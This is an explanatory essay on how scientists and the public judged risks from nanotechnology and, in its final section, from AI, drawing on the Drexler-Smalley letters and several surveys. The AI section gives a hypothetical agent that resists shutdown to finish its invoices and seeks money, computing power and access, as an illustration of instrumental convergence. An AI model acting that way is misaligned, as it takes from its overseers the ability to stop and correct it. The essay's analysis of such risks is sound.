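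Drexler chose the dry option and described a desktop "nanofactory" in which conveyors would carry molecules to computer-controlled positioning devices, and larger devices would join the small parts into bigger ones. The machine would control which molecules met, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random in a liquid and some react in the wrong place. Drexler claimed that, with suitable molecules, a device could carry out around a million reactions per second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. He referred readers to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the supporting analysis.

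This did not persuade Smalley. He replied that if a robot arm pushed two molecules together, they would react, but most of the time it would be the wrong reaction. To get the right one, he argued, the machine would have to guide many atoms at once through a precise sequence of arrangements, which would require something very much like an enzyme and a liquid for it to work in. He had never seen a convincing argument that positioning alone could produce more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

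By this point the disagreement had narrowed from whether assemblers are possible to how many chemical reactions a machine can steer by position alone. If there are many, Drexler's factory is at least worth trying to design, but if there are only a handful, it could make very little. Nobody could settle this in an exchange of four letters, but chemists could investigate it by modelling candidate reactions one at a time and then trying them in the laboratory.

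Smalley identified a real gap in Drexler's case, since no one had shown a working device. But he also treated the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him, which does not follow. To justify saying "never", Smalley needed to show that no tool could do the work without water, but he had shown only that the tools of living cells need it. Drexler's claim that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny" is also weak evidence, because a theory can go unrefuted for ten years if few chemists try to refute it.

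In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, Bueno traces the deadlock to deeper disagreements about the proper goals, methods and theories of nanotechnology. Drexler argued as an engineer and saw control, transport and error rates as problems with known solutions, such as conveyors and spare parts. Smalley, arguing as a chemist, saw the reaction itself as the whole difficulty, so each thought the other had changed the subject.

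### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

Smalley predicted in his final letter that there would never be a "self-replicating mechanical nanobot". Six months later, in June 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need one. Their paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", appeared in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*.

A grey goo machine would have to survive in the wild. It would need to find its own raw materials and energy, withstand heat, sunlight and damage, and carry everything needed to copy itself. A positioning device in a factory depends on the factory for materials, power and instructions, and stops without them. A nanofactory could still build another nanofactory, so output could keep doubling, which explains the word "exponential" in the title. But someone would have to supply each new factory with materials and power.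 Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, added that manufacturing without self-replicating machines would be simpler and more efficient. If he was right, companies would have no commercial reason to build self-replicating machines.

According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), Drexler still held that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. The argument rules out an accident in which ordinary manufacturing gets out of hand, but somebody might still build such a machine on purpose.

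Drexler and Phoenix worried more about power and war. In his letters to Smalley, Drexler had argued that machinery with parts a million times smaller could repeat its motions a million times as often, and so produce a million times as much for its weight. A country with such factories could presumably arm itself very quickly, and Drexler compared failing to develop them to unilateral disarmament. In 2004 he wanted the public to discuss research paths and strategic competition. In the same Times Higher Education article, he called grey goo "an obsolete distraction" and complained that an Australian newspaper had reported him as saying that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that it might produce powerful weapons.

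Two small organisations tried to keep attention on these dangers. One was the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research. Its executive director, Treder (2004), announced the paper in *Grey Goo in Perspective* and said that fear of runaway machines was drawing attention away from more serious risks of molecular manufacturing. The other was Drexler's own Foresight Institute, which promoted voluntary safety guidelines for developers. Its *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) listed safety guidelines for future development among the paper's subjects. Such guidelines take little effort to write before a technology exists, and they are easier to agree on then because nobody has yet invested in work that would break them. But no laboratory has had an assembler to apply them to, so nobody knows whether developers would follow them.

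In Britain, official attention focused on nanoparticles rather than self-replicating machines. Remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 had led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into grey goo, a scientist recalled in Physics World. The scientist belonged to a nanotechnology working group set up by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and he called its report "a welcome dose of common sense". The academies published the report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, on 29 July 2004, seven weeks after Phoenix and Drexler's paper. Its summary identifies an immediate need for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for regulation to control exposure. Scientists could start that research at once, with materials that factories were already producing, but it did not address Drexler's worry about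 weapons.

### Money, fear and respectability

According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from it. The US government had launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which funded research, in 2000, the year of Joy's essay. The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of dismissing Joy's concerns because they endangered that funding. The institute also had a stake, since Drexler wanted the government to add an engineering programme for molecular manufacturing.

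Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by describing a talk he had just given to about 700 school students near Houston. The students had been asked to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he had read the 30 best. Nearly half of them assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Selected essays by young nanotechnology enthusiasts are a poor sample of public opinion, and the Hart polls of the following years found that the public had barely heard of nanotechnology. But Smalley may well have seen the students' fear as the start of a backlash.

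Smalley was doing what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary-work. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) describes how scientists publicly attribute selected characteristics to science so that some other activity falls outside it. This helps them win authority and career opportunities, deny these to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research. His examples include John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall had to distinguish science from religion, which had authority over people's beliefs, and from practical engineering, which many Britons credited with the steam engine and the telegraph.

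Smalley placed Drexler outside "real chemistry", saying that he lived in "a pretend world" and told bedtime stories. Drexler did boundary-work too, listing his journal articles and his MIT doctorate, appealing to well-established physical principles, and tracing his programme to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who later won a Nobel Prize. By 2004 he was also distancing himself from grey goo, which had become an embarrassment to anyone who wanted molecular manufacturing taken seriously.

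Journalists had helped to separate serious science from futurism before Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters. MIT Technology Review told readers that Smalley's hopes for nanotechnology were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'", and mentioned his Nobel Prize and his new $33 million research centre. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that boundary-work was also done by "para-scientific media" such as *Chemical & Engineering News*, which have close ties to scientific journals but also address other kinds of experts. In their account, these media reduced many uncertainties about nanotechnology to two opposed positions, attracted readers with the conflict, and influenced policy and research agendas. Neither position, "inevitable" or "never", represented a chemist who thought that some positional chemistry might work in fifty years.

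The falling-out may have been less calculated than the money makes it look. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) reconstructs the history of American nanotechnology from 1986 to 2005, using interviews with 16 scientists, officials and futurists, as well as 52 Foresight newsletters, 262 items from the journal *Science* and 12 congressional hearings. Futurists and science fiction writers made the idea of nanotechnology familiar and exciting to the public and to government. Scientists then took over the word and applied it to many kinds of existing nanoscale research. Once the national programme began, they sidelined the futurists.

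But people still associated the word "nanotechnology" with self-replicating machines. Granqvist and Laurila conclude that scientists who benefit from a popular idea become vulnerable to outsiders who have their own version of it, which limits how well boundary-work can protect them. A carbon nanotube researcher who had never thought about assemblers could be asked about the end of the world because her grant was labelled "nanotechnology". That gave her a strong reason to call grey goo science fiction, whether or not she had examined the chemistry.

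### Exclusion and refutation

None of this shows that the warning was right, because scientists may have selfish reasons for excluding an idea that is also false. Gieryn's everyday examples of boundaries include schools that teach chemistry but not alchemy, and a funding agency that supports physicists but not psychics.

The timing suggests that Smalley's chemical objections were more than a cover for his interest in funding. In *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, an expert already gave fat fingers and sticky fingers as the two obstacles to assemblers and called the people pursuing them "a fan club". This was three years before Joy's essay and the national programme. When Smalley's article appeared in 2001, Finney (2001) told an e-mail discussion list that it contained nothing really new for those who knew Smalley's criticisms. Joy's physicists had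 doubted the technology around 1990, when there was no large budget to defend.

Other evidence suggests exclusion. Drexler twice asked in his letters for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, and Smalley did not take up the request in his replies. A scientist who cares only about the merits would normally welcome such a review, especially if he expects to win. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, claimed in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler in the dozen years since he set out his ideas in detail. It added that politicians who voted for nanotechnology funding thought they were investing in his vision. If so, scientists accepted money that the vision had helped to raise while telling the public it was a fantasy.

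The answer also depends on which warning one means. The best-known one, that ordinary manufacturing could accidentally release grey goo, was rejected for good reasons, the clearest of which came from its own originator. The warning about weapons made by molecular factories would be wrong if Smalley was right that chemistry rules out assemblers, but the published exchange did not settle that, and neither the frightened students nor the funding programme had any bearing on it. Researchers who wanted to distance themselves from grey goo could ignore both warnings, and they had no professional reason to find out whether the two deserved the same treatment.

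Joy thought the breakthrough was likely within 20 years, but that period ended in 2020 and there is still no assembler. His forecast looks poor, and the physicists who told him not to expect anything soon look right. It is less clear whether Drexler's physics was wrong, because he had said success would take a large coordinated engineering effort, and in 2003 he was still asking for one to begin.

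## Scientists, companies and workers who make nanomaterials

Most nanoscientists dismissed grey goo, but a sizeable minority worried about ordinary nanomaterials, a larger share than among the public. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, compared two American surveys from the early summer of 2007 with identically worded questions. Interviewers questioned 1,015 adults by telephone, with a response rate of 31%. For the survey of scientists, the researchers searched more than 90,000 nanotechnology publications for American authors whose work others had cited at least five times. They posted a questionnaire to about 1,000 of these authors, excluding students, and 363 replied.

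Scientists and members of the public said whether they agreed that nanotechnology might lead to each of seven harms. The public agreed more often about five of them: loss of privacy through tiny surveillance devices, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs, and self-replicating robots. Scientists agreed more often about pollution and new health problems. Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), a blog post on the results, reports that more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health. Self-replicating robots worried the fewest people in both groups, about one in ten of the public and one in twenty scientists, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

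Nanoscientists were less worried than the public about harms that would depend mostly on governments, employers or terrorists, but more worried about toxic effects, for which people might blame the scientists themselves. In earlier disputes over nuclear energy and genetically modified food, scientists had mostly seen less risk than the public. An obvious explanation is that people play down the dangers of a technology they earn their living from. If insiders always did this, nanoscientists should have been less worried than the public about every harm, especially those their own materials might cause.

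Scientists also had more opportunity to worry about toxic effects. Scheufele and colleagues point out that researchers and officials had been debating the lack of safety research for some time, while the public heard little about it. In November 2006, for example, an environmental group lobbied the US government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles, and Amazon and another retailer removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products, but few shoppers noticed. The scientists' concern was mild. Patheos quotes Scheufele as explaining, "They're saying, 'we don't know. The research hasn't been done.'"

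In a Swiss study, by contrast, lay people saw significantly higher risks in nanotechnology than experts did, Michael Siegrist, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, told Nanowerk (2007). His team compared 375 lay people with only 46 experts, whom it had not selected at random, and asked about applications of nanotechnology rather than a list of harms. The two results may be compatible, because the American scientists were also less worried than the public about most of the harms they were asked about. *Opinion on Nanotechnology* (2008), a separate survey of 177 American researchers, supports Scheufele's finding about what worried scientists. The researchers saw the greatest risks in public health and the environment, and considered existing regulation least adequate in those areas.

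### Engineers and toxicologists

Nanoscientists include people who develop new materials and people who test whether those materials do harm. Mikael Johansson, an anthropologist, spent a year among nanoscientists at Chalmers, a technical university in Sweden, and another at the University of California. He watched them work, socialised with them, and interviewed 74 nanoscientists, mainly electrical and physical engineers, and 29 toxicologists. Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, report that both groups shared the same norms for working safely in the laboratory but thought about risk very differently. The engineers played it down, emphasised what the materials could do, and spoke of them with affection. The toxicologists stressed that nanomaterials were unpredictable and thought some might be highly dangerous.

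Earlier research by Powell, which Johansson and Boholm discuss, found the same division and traced it to whether scientists see themselves as innovators or as guardians of public health. Daily routine may also contribute. Much nanoscience takes place in cleanrooms, laboratories with filtered air where researchers cover themselves from head to foot because dust from their bodies can ruin an experiment. Researchers who do this every day may not readily consider that the sample could contaminate them.

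Timing weakens the comparison, because Johansson interviewed the Swedish engineers in 2003 and 2004 and met the toxicologists in 2009, by which time toxicologists had published more evidence of possible harm. But he also interviewed 23 nanoscientists in California, so the Swedish interviews are not the only evidence of a difference between engineers and toxicologists.

These findings change what one can conclude from the 2007 survey because its published results do not separate engineers from toxicologists. The 30% who worried about health could be spread evenly across the field or concentrated among people whose job is to look for harm. The survey still shows that insiders do not always play risks down, but it does not rule out that people tend to play down the risks of materials they develop themselves.

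### What managers believed and what their companies did

Companies had few rules to follow. US regulators treated nanoscale substances the same as larger pieces of those substances. Becker (2013) argues in *Nanotechnology in the marketplace*, an interview study of the industry, that the technology's future would therefore depend greatly on how the industry viewed the risks. In practice, a manager often decided whether a laboratory bought an air filter.

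In the summer of 2006, a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked such managers about their beliefs and practices. The group invited 357 organisations around the world to take part, and 82 did (Conti, Killpack and colleagues, 2008, *Health and Safety Practices in the Nanomaterials Workplace*). Most were companies, 23 were research laboratories, and about half were in Asia. Managers, scientists and safety officers answered on behalf of their organisations.

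When asked whether the nanomaterials they handled posed any special risks, 35 organisations said no, 25 described risks, 12 did not know and 10 gave no answer. Inhalation was the risk they named most often, followed by fire. Only one mentioned harm to the environment. Two accurate summaries of this survey give opposite impressions. *First Comprehensive Survey of Nanotechnology Safety Practices, Conducted by UC Santa Barbara* (Gallessich, 2006), a university press release, said that many companies and laboratories believed nanoparticles might pose specific risks, while the abstract of the 2008 paper says that many did not.

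Readers can use the paper's counts to compare what organisations believed with what they said they did. Two organisations that gave a view on risk did not answer the question about measuring particles.

| | Saw no special risk | Described risks | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a safety programme or training for nanomaterials | 19 of 35 (54%) | 22 of 25 (88%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Required protective equipment | 21 of 35 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
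| Measured nanoparticles in the workplace | 7 of 34 (21%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Had special disposal for nanomaterial waste | 3 of 35 (9%) | 7 of 25 (28%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

More than half of the organisations that saw no special risk took special precautions anyway, which Conti and colleagues call a "just in case" attitude. Of the organisations that described risks, 10 of 24 did not measure whether their staff were breathing the particles, and 18 of 25 had no special way to dispose of the waste. Conti's team concluded that having a safety programme was unrelated to believing in special risks. That seems too strong, since 88% of the organisations that described risks had a programme, compared with 54% of those that saw none. Belief clearly mattered more for measuring particles, which takes extra instruments and effort.

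Organisations that already managed safety in general were much more likely to take precautions with nanomaterials. Of the 60 organisations with a general safety programme and staff to run it, 46 also had a programme or training for nanomaterials. None of the nine organisations without a general programme or safety staff did. A company that already employed someone to manage the risks of solvents and machinery could make that person responsible for nanoparticles too, whether or not the director was worried about them.

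Some of the precautions were poor. Some respondents said they switched off the fan in their fume hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws air away from the user, when handling dry powder to avoid losing any, and relied on the glass screen. Two organisations that worked only with dry powders recommended nothing more protective than disposable dust masks. Four described monitoring with devices that cannot measure anything as small as a nanoparticle. One advised employees who had inhaled nanoparticles to take milk and unrefined sugar, a remedy with some support from experiments on rats.

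Actual practice may have been worse than these answers suggest. More than three-quarters of the organisations invited did not take part, those that did were probably more careful than average, and nobody visited them to check.

The group ran a revised survey of companies only in 2009 and 2010. In *Reported Practices and Perceived Risks for Environmental Health, Safety, and Product Stewardship*, Baumgartner, Carr and colleagues (2010) report answers from 60 companies, of which 45% had a safety programme specifically for nanomaterials. They give the comparable figure for the first survey, in 2006, as 58% and suggest that the drop might be because that survey included laboratories, but this is unlikely, because laboratories had been less likely than companies to have such programmes. Most of the new sample was also North American, and North American organisations had been the most likely to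 have nanomaterial programmes or training in 2006, so both changes should have raised the figure. In the new survey, 63% of start-ups had a programme, compared with 28% of established companies.

Seventy-eight companies in 14 countries answered the survey. Cassandra Engeman, who presented the results, said 13% had no safety programme of any kind, according to the New Haven Independent's *Survey shows confusion on protecting nano workers*. More than 60% said they monitored work areas for nanoparticles, about twice the share in 2006. But a significant number cleaned up by sweeping or vacuuming, which is more likely to blow nanoparticles back into the air than to remove them.

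### Why companies did not do more

Some managers thought their materials were familiar. Respondents in 2006 who saw no special risk often explained that the hazard came from the chemical itself, whatever the particle size, that they handled only small amounts, or that the particles were locked inside a solid. The last two are reasonable grounds for expecting little exposure, but the first is weaker because particle size is what worries toxicologists. Others saw no special risk because their precautions already dealt with it, so the 35 organisations that answered "no" include some that had considered the hazard and acted.

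Others trusted their existing procedures. In a survey of 40 German and Swiss companies, most respondents considered their risk assessment and safety measures adequate and expected very little exposure or release into the environment. But only four had any data on exposure or release, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. The survey's main result was that most of the companies did no risk assessment (Nanowerk, *Majority of nanotechnology companies do not perform any form of risk assessment*, 2008).

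The most common complaint was a lack of information. In the 2006 survey, 44 organisations reported obstacles to setting up a safety programme for nanomaterials, and 31 of them named missing information or inconsistent guidelines. EHS Today's *Nanotechnology Companies Need Safety Guidance* describes a survey of American companies in which 50% said there was too little information to quantify the risks and 33% did not believe their materials or processes posed any. David Rejeski of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies said that firms were "flying somewhat blind".

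Some respondents in 2006 saw no special risk because toxicologists had not demonstrated one, but the lack of evidence would be reassuring only if toxicologists had tested the material thoroughly. Only 22 of the 82 organisations tested their own materials or paid someone else to do so, and several said that cost limited their testing.

Only 12 organisations named internal obstacles, such as cost or low priority, while 37 named obstacles outside the organisation. Managers may have been right that the main obstacles were external, but it is also easier to tell an interviewer that the government has not issued guidance than to admit that safety is a low priority for the company.

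Companies did not always share what they knew either. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked manufacturers to voluntarily submit information on their nanomaterials. Occupational Health & Safety's *Nanomaterials Reporting Program Just Scratches Surface of Industry Use* (2009), drawing on an Environmental Defense Fund account, reports that after nearly a year the EPA had received submissions on fewer than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials it thought were probably in commercial production. The submissions contained little safety data, and the EPA withheld much of the information from the public. Many companies may have had no safety data to send. But if regulators wait for data from companies while companies wait for guidance from regulators, each can reasonably say the other should act first.

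The person who decides on a precaution is often not the person it protects. A manager compares the cost of a filtered enclosure, which the company must pay now, with lung damage that an employee might develop many years later. The possibility of a lawsuit gives the company some reason to care about that damage, but only if a doctor could trace it to the workplace. A technician who would be exposed to the material might weigh the same facts quite differently.

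### What is known about the workers

The company surveys do not show what technicians thought. Engeman said that workers' views were "missing from the discussion", and later researchers have done little to add them. Kirkegaard, Kines and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Perceptions and Safety Cultures in the Handling of Nanomaterials in Academia*, interviewed the people responsible for safety at six academic institutions and six companies, not the people who handled the materials. Johansson observed scientists who worked with nanomaterials themselves, but university researchers usually have far more scientific training and more control over their work than factory employees, so their awareness is a poor guide to awareness on a production line.

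More recent surveys of companies are small. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards and recommends precautions, surveyed North American companies in late 2019, partly to learn whether its advice was reaching them. Only 45 companies or organisations took part, and 38% of them had used at least one NIOSH resource to learn about safe handling, according to *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety* (2022). This is low after more than a decade of published guidance, though some of the others may have got the same advice elsewhere.

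Many employers are very small. *An Exploratory Assessment of Applying Risk Management Practices to Engineered Nanomaterials* (2019) surveyed 34 companies internationally, and 62% had ten employees or fewer. Companies that small are unlikely to employ a safety officer. In 2006, the nine organisations that had no safety staff and no general safety programme also had no programme or training for nanomaterials.

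Experts interviewed in Singapore for *Nanomaterial Safety Management in Practice* described a shift from treating nanomaterials as special cases to including them in ordinary chemical safety. This could help small companies, which would need only one system, but it could also leave workers less aware that they handle nanomaterials. The experts wanted better data on actual exposure before regulators made the change, and one doubted that exposure limits would be workable unless someone first studied their social and economic effects.

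### From a laboratory mouse to a technician

Marco, a hypothetical technician, works for a twelve-person company that makes light, stiff panels for boats. Twice a week he opens a bag of carbon nanotubes, which look like soot, weighs out some powder and stirs it into liquid resin. Most of his possible exposure comes in the minutes before the powder is wet.

Toxicologists are the first people who could know of a danger to Marco. They have found that some carbon nanotubes cause inflammation and scarring in the lungs of mice and rats, and that some may penetrate the membrane around the lungs. The effects on people are uncertain. Nanotubes differ in length, thickness and purity, so a result for one product may not apply to the powder in his bag. If nobody has tested that powder, there may be no specific warning to pass on.

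Marco's employer relies on the supplier's safety data sheet, which lists a product's hazards and explains how to handle it, and does not read toxicology journals. In the 2006 survey, these sheets were the most common form of safety guidance that organisations gave their customers, but they usually described the bulk form of the material. Conti and colleagues warned that standard sheets do not address the characteristics of nanomaterials. If the supplier copied the entry for graphite, another form of carbon, the sheet could be accurate about graphite but omit everything the toxicologists had learned about nanotubes.

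Even if the sheet is good, someone at the company has to read it and turn it into a procedure. *NIOSH Guide Helps Small, Medium-Sized Nanotechnology Businesses Protect Workers*, from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, describes a guide for companies like Marco's. The guide recommends the usual hierarchy of controls, in which an employer first tries to remove the hazard or replace it with something safer, then encloses or ventilates it, then changes working procedures, and relies on masks and gloves only for what remains. Marco's employer could buy nanotubes already mixed into resin, so he never handled dry powder. If that cost too much, it could put the weighing scale inside a filtered enclosure. Either would cost more than dust masks but protect him better.

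Marco may also undo a good control without knowing it. If the fan in the enclosure blows expensive powder off the scale, he has an obvious reason to switch it off, and he will see no harm when he does. He would leave it on when nobody is checking only if he knew why it mattered. When he sweeps up a spill, the floor looks clean, but the particles in the air are too small to see. An instrument could detect them, but his company does not own one.

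A survey of managers could record Marco's company as aware of the risk and equipped to deal with it, even if he had never heard that nanotubes might harm his lungs. Alternatively, he might have read about the mice and asked for an enclosure, only for his employer to refuse to pay for one. He would then be aware, concerned and engaged, but his exposure would be no lower.

The panels eventually reach a boatyard, where another worker cuts and sands them. She depends on Marco's company to tell her that they contain nanotubes. In the survey by Baumgartner and colleagues, 69% of American companies said they advertised or otherwise disclosed the nanomaterials in their products, compared with 94% of companies based elsewhere.

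## What AI researchers know and think about catastrophic risk

Surveys of AI researchers have asked different questions about risk, so the same researcher could honestly give answers that seem contradictory. In one survey, more than three-quarters of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. In another, about 3% of answers named existential risk as the greatest worry. In a third, half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

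### What experts had heard of

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of AI safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people who had published a peer-reviewed paper or worked for at least a year in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked in AI safety. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

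He asked how much they agreed with nine statements based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows six statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and each group's average score (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree).

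| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
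| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

Field describes two opposed views. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that its operators can switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they want more caution. The evidence is that respondents who agreed with one "tool" statement were more likely to agree with the others. This correlation would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two extremes, so it doesn't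 show that they have split into two camps.

Respondents agreed most often with the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field gives the figure as 78% in his abstract and 77% in his results. This is a weak sign of alarm, because 43% of respondents agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that researchers should take a risk seriously and that activists exaggerate it. But holding both does not commit a researcher to changing their own work.

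Field also asked how well respondents knew some concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to process 10,000 invoices. If someone shuts the agent down halfway, the remaining invoices stay unprocessed. A sufficiently capable agent whose only goal was to process the invoices would have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving. The same holds for almost any other task. Money, computing power and access to other systems would also help with most tasks, so the agent might seek these too.

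At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, although Field's abstract says only 21% had. His detailed results show that 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it and knew no more, so the true share who had heard of it may be higher than 37%.

The 63% figure may overstate how many experts had not met the idea of instrumental convergence. Since 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, at least 14% must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without knowing much about the term. Experts are also often unfamiliar with technical terms outside their specialism. For example, 41% of the sample knew little or nothing about Markov random fields, a statistical model taught in machine-learning courses. But 33% were just as unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem, the challenge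 of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Specialisation is a weaker explanation for this, because alignment is the central problem of AI safety.

### Unfamiliarity and low concern

Experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. For instance, Field asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated fairly weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, statistically accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

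Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, giving sceptics the research to read could do much to raise concern. But the causation could run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about scalable oversight, while those who think the whole subject is science fiction will probably read little of it.

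People's jobs could also explain both their familiarity with these terms and their worry. Safety researchers use the terms at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were worried. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about ten of the 111 were safety researchers, so this small group could produce much of the difference. Repeating the calculation without them would test this.

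The Americans who knew the most about nanotechnology liked it most, but in Kahan's experiment, giving people information about it did not change average opinion. The experts who know the most about AI safety are instead the most worried, but here too, their knowledge may not be the cause.

Field ran a small experiment to test this. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, one was from Bill Joy's essay of 2000, and one was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so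 the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Respondents would also learn much less from five minutes with an excerpt than from studying the field.

Long conversations may do more to change researchers' beliefs. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and presented the main arguments for risk. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is some evidence that hearing the arguments can change minds, but the interviewees were judging their own beliefs, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

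### The worry researchers name first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the University College London (UCL) survey in which 3.4% of answers to an open question concerned existential risk. The team deliberately avoided asking for predictions. In June and July 2024, they e-mailed 99,516 researchers chosen at random from those who had written some 43,000 AI papers posted online since 2020. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses come from only 4.3% of those invited.

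The survey included lists of possible benefits and harms and an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Some respondents worried that people are too concerned about AI. Hype accounted for 5.1% of answers, and one respondent complained that people either overrate AI or treat it as inherently evil, like something from a science fiction film.

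The share of answers about advanced AI depends on which categories are counted. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three labels each. "Alignment and control" was separate from "existential risk" and slightly larger, at 4.0%. Together with "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment", these two categories cover at most 12% of answers, because one answer could have several of the labels. An answer about terrorists using AI to make a virus would presumably have been labelled as malicious use. The 3.4% for "existential risk" is therefore a fair count of people whose chief worry was extinction or an AI takeover, but not of everyone whose chief worry was a catastrophe of some kind.

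O'Donovan's team calls the low figure a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety. That is a reasonable response to newspaper headlines that present extinction as researchers' main concern, but the figure is weaker evidence about the risk itself because the question did not ask how likely any outcome was.

The researchers were nonetheless much more optimistic about AI than the public. Among those surveyed, 87% thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of British adults in an official survey the year before. Researchers who worked for companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. They may be playing down the dangers of their own products, but Karanam, who did most of the sorting, points out that the share who named existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities.

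### The probability they give when asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers about the distant future since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and Grace and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares 1,321 of these answers with the output of language models, notes that people's estimates of this risk vary widely.

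The result produced headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and several researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected their criticisms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some questions required respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He said the questions did not specify how extinction would happen and distracted from more urgent harms.

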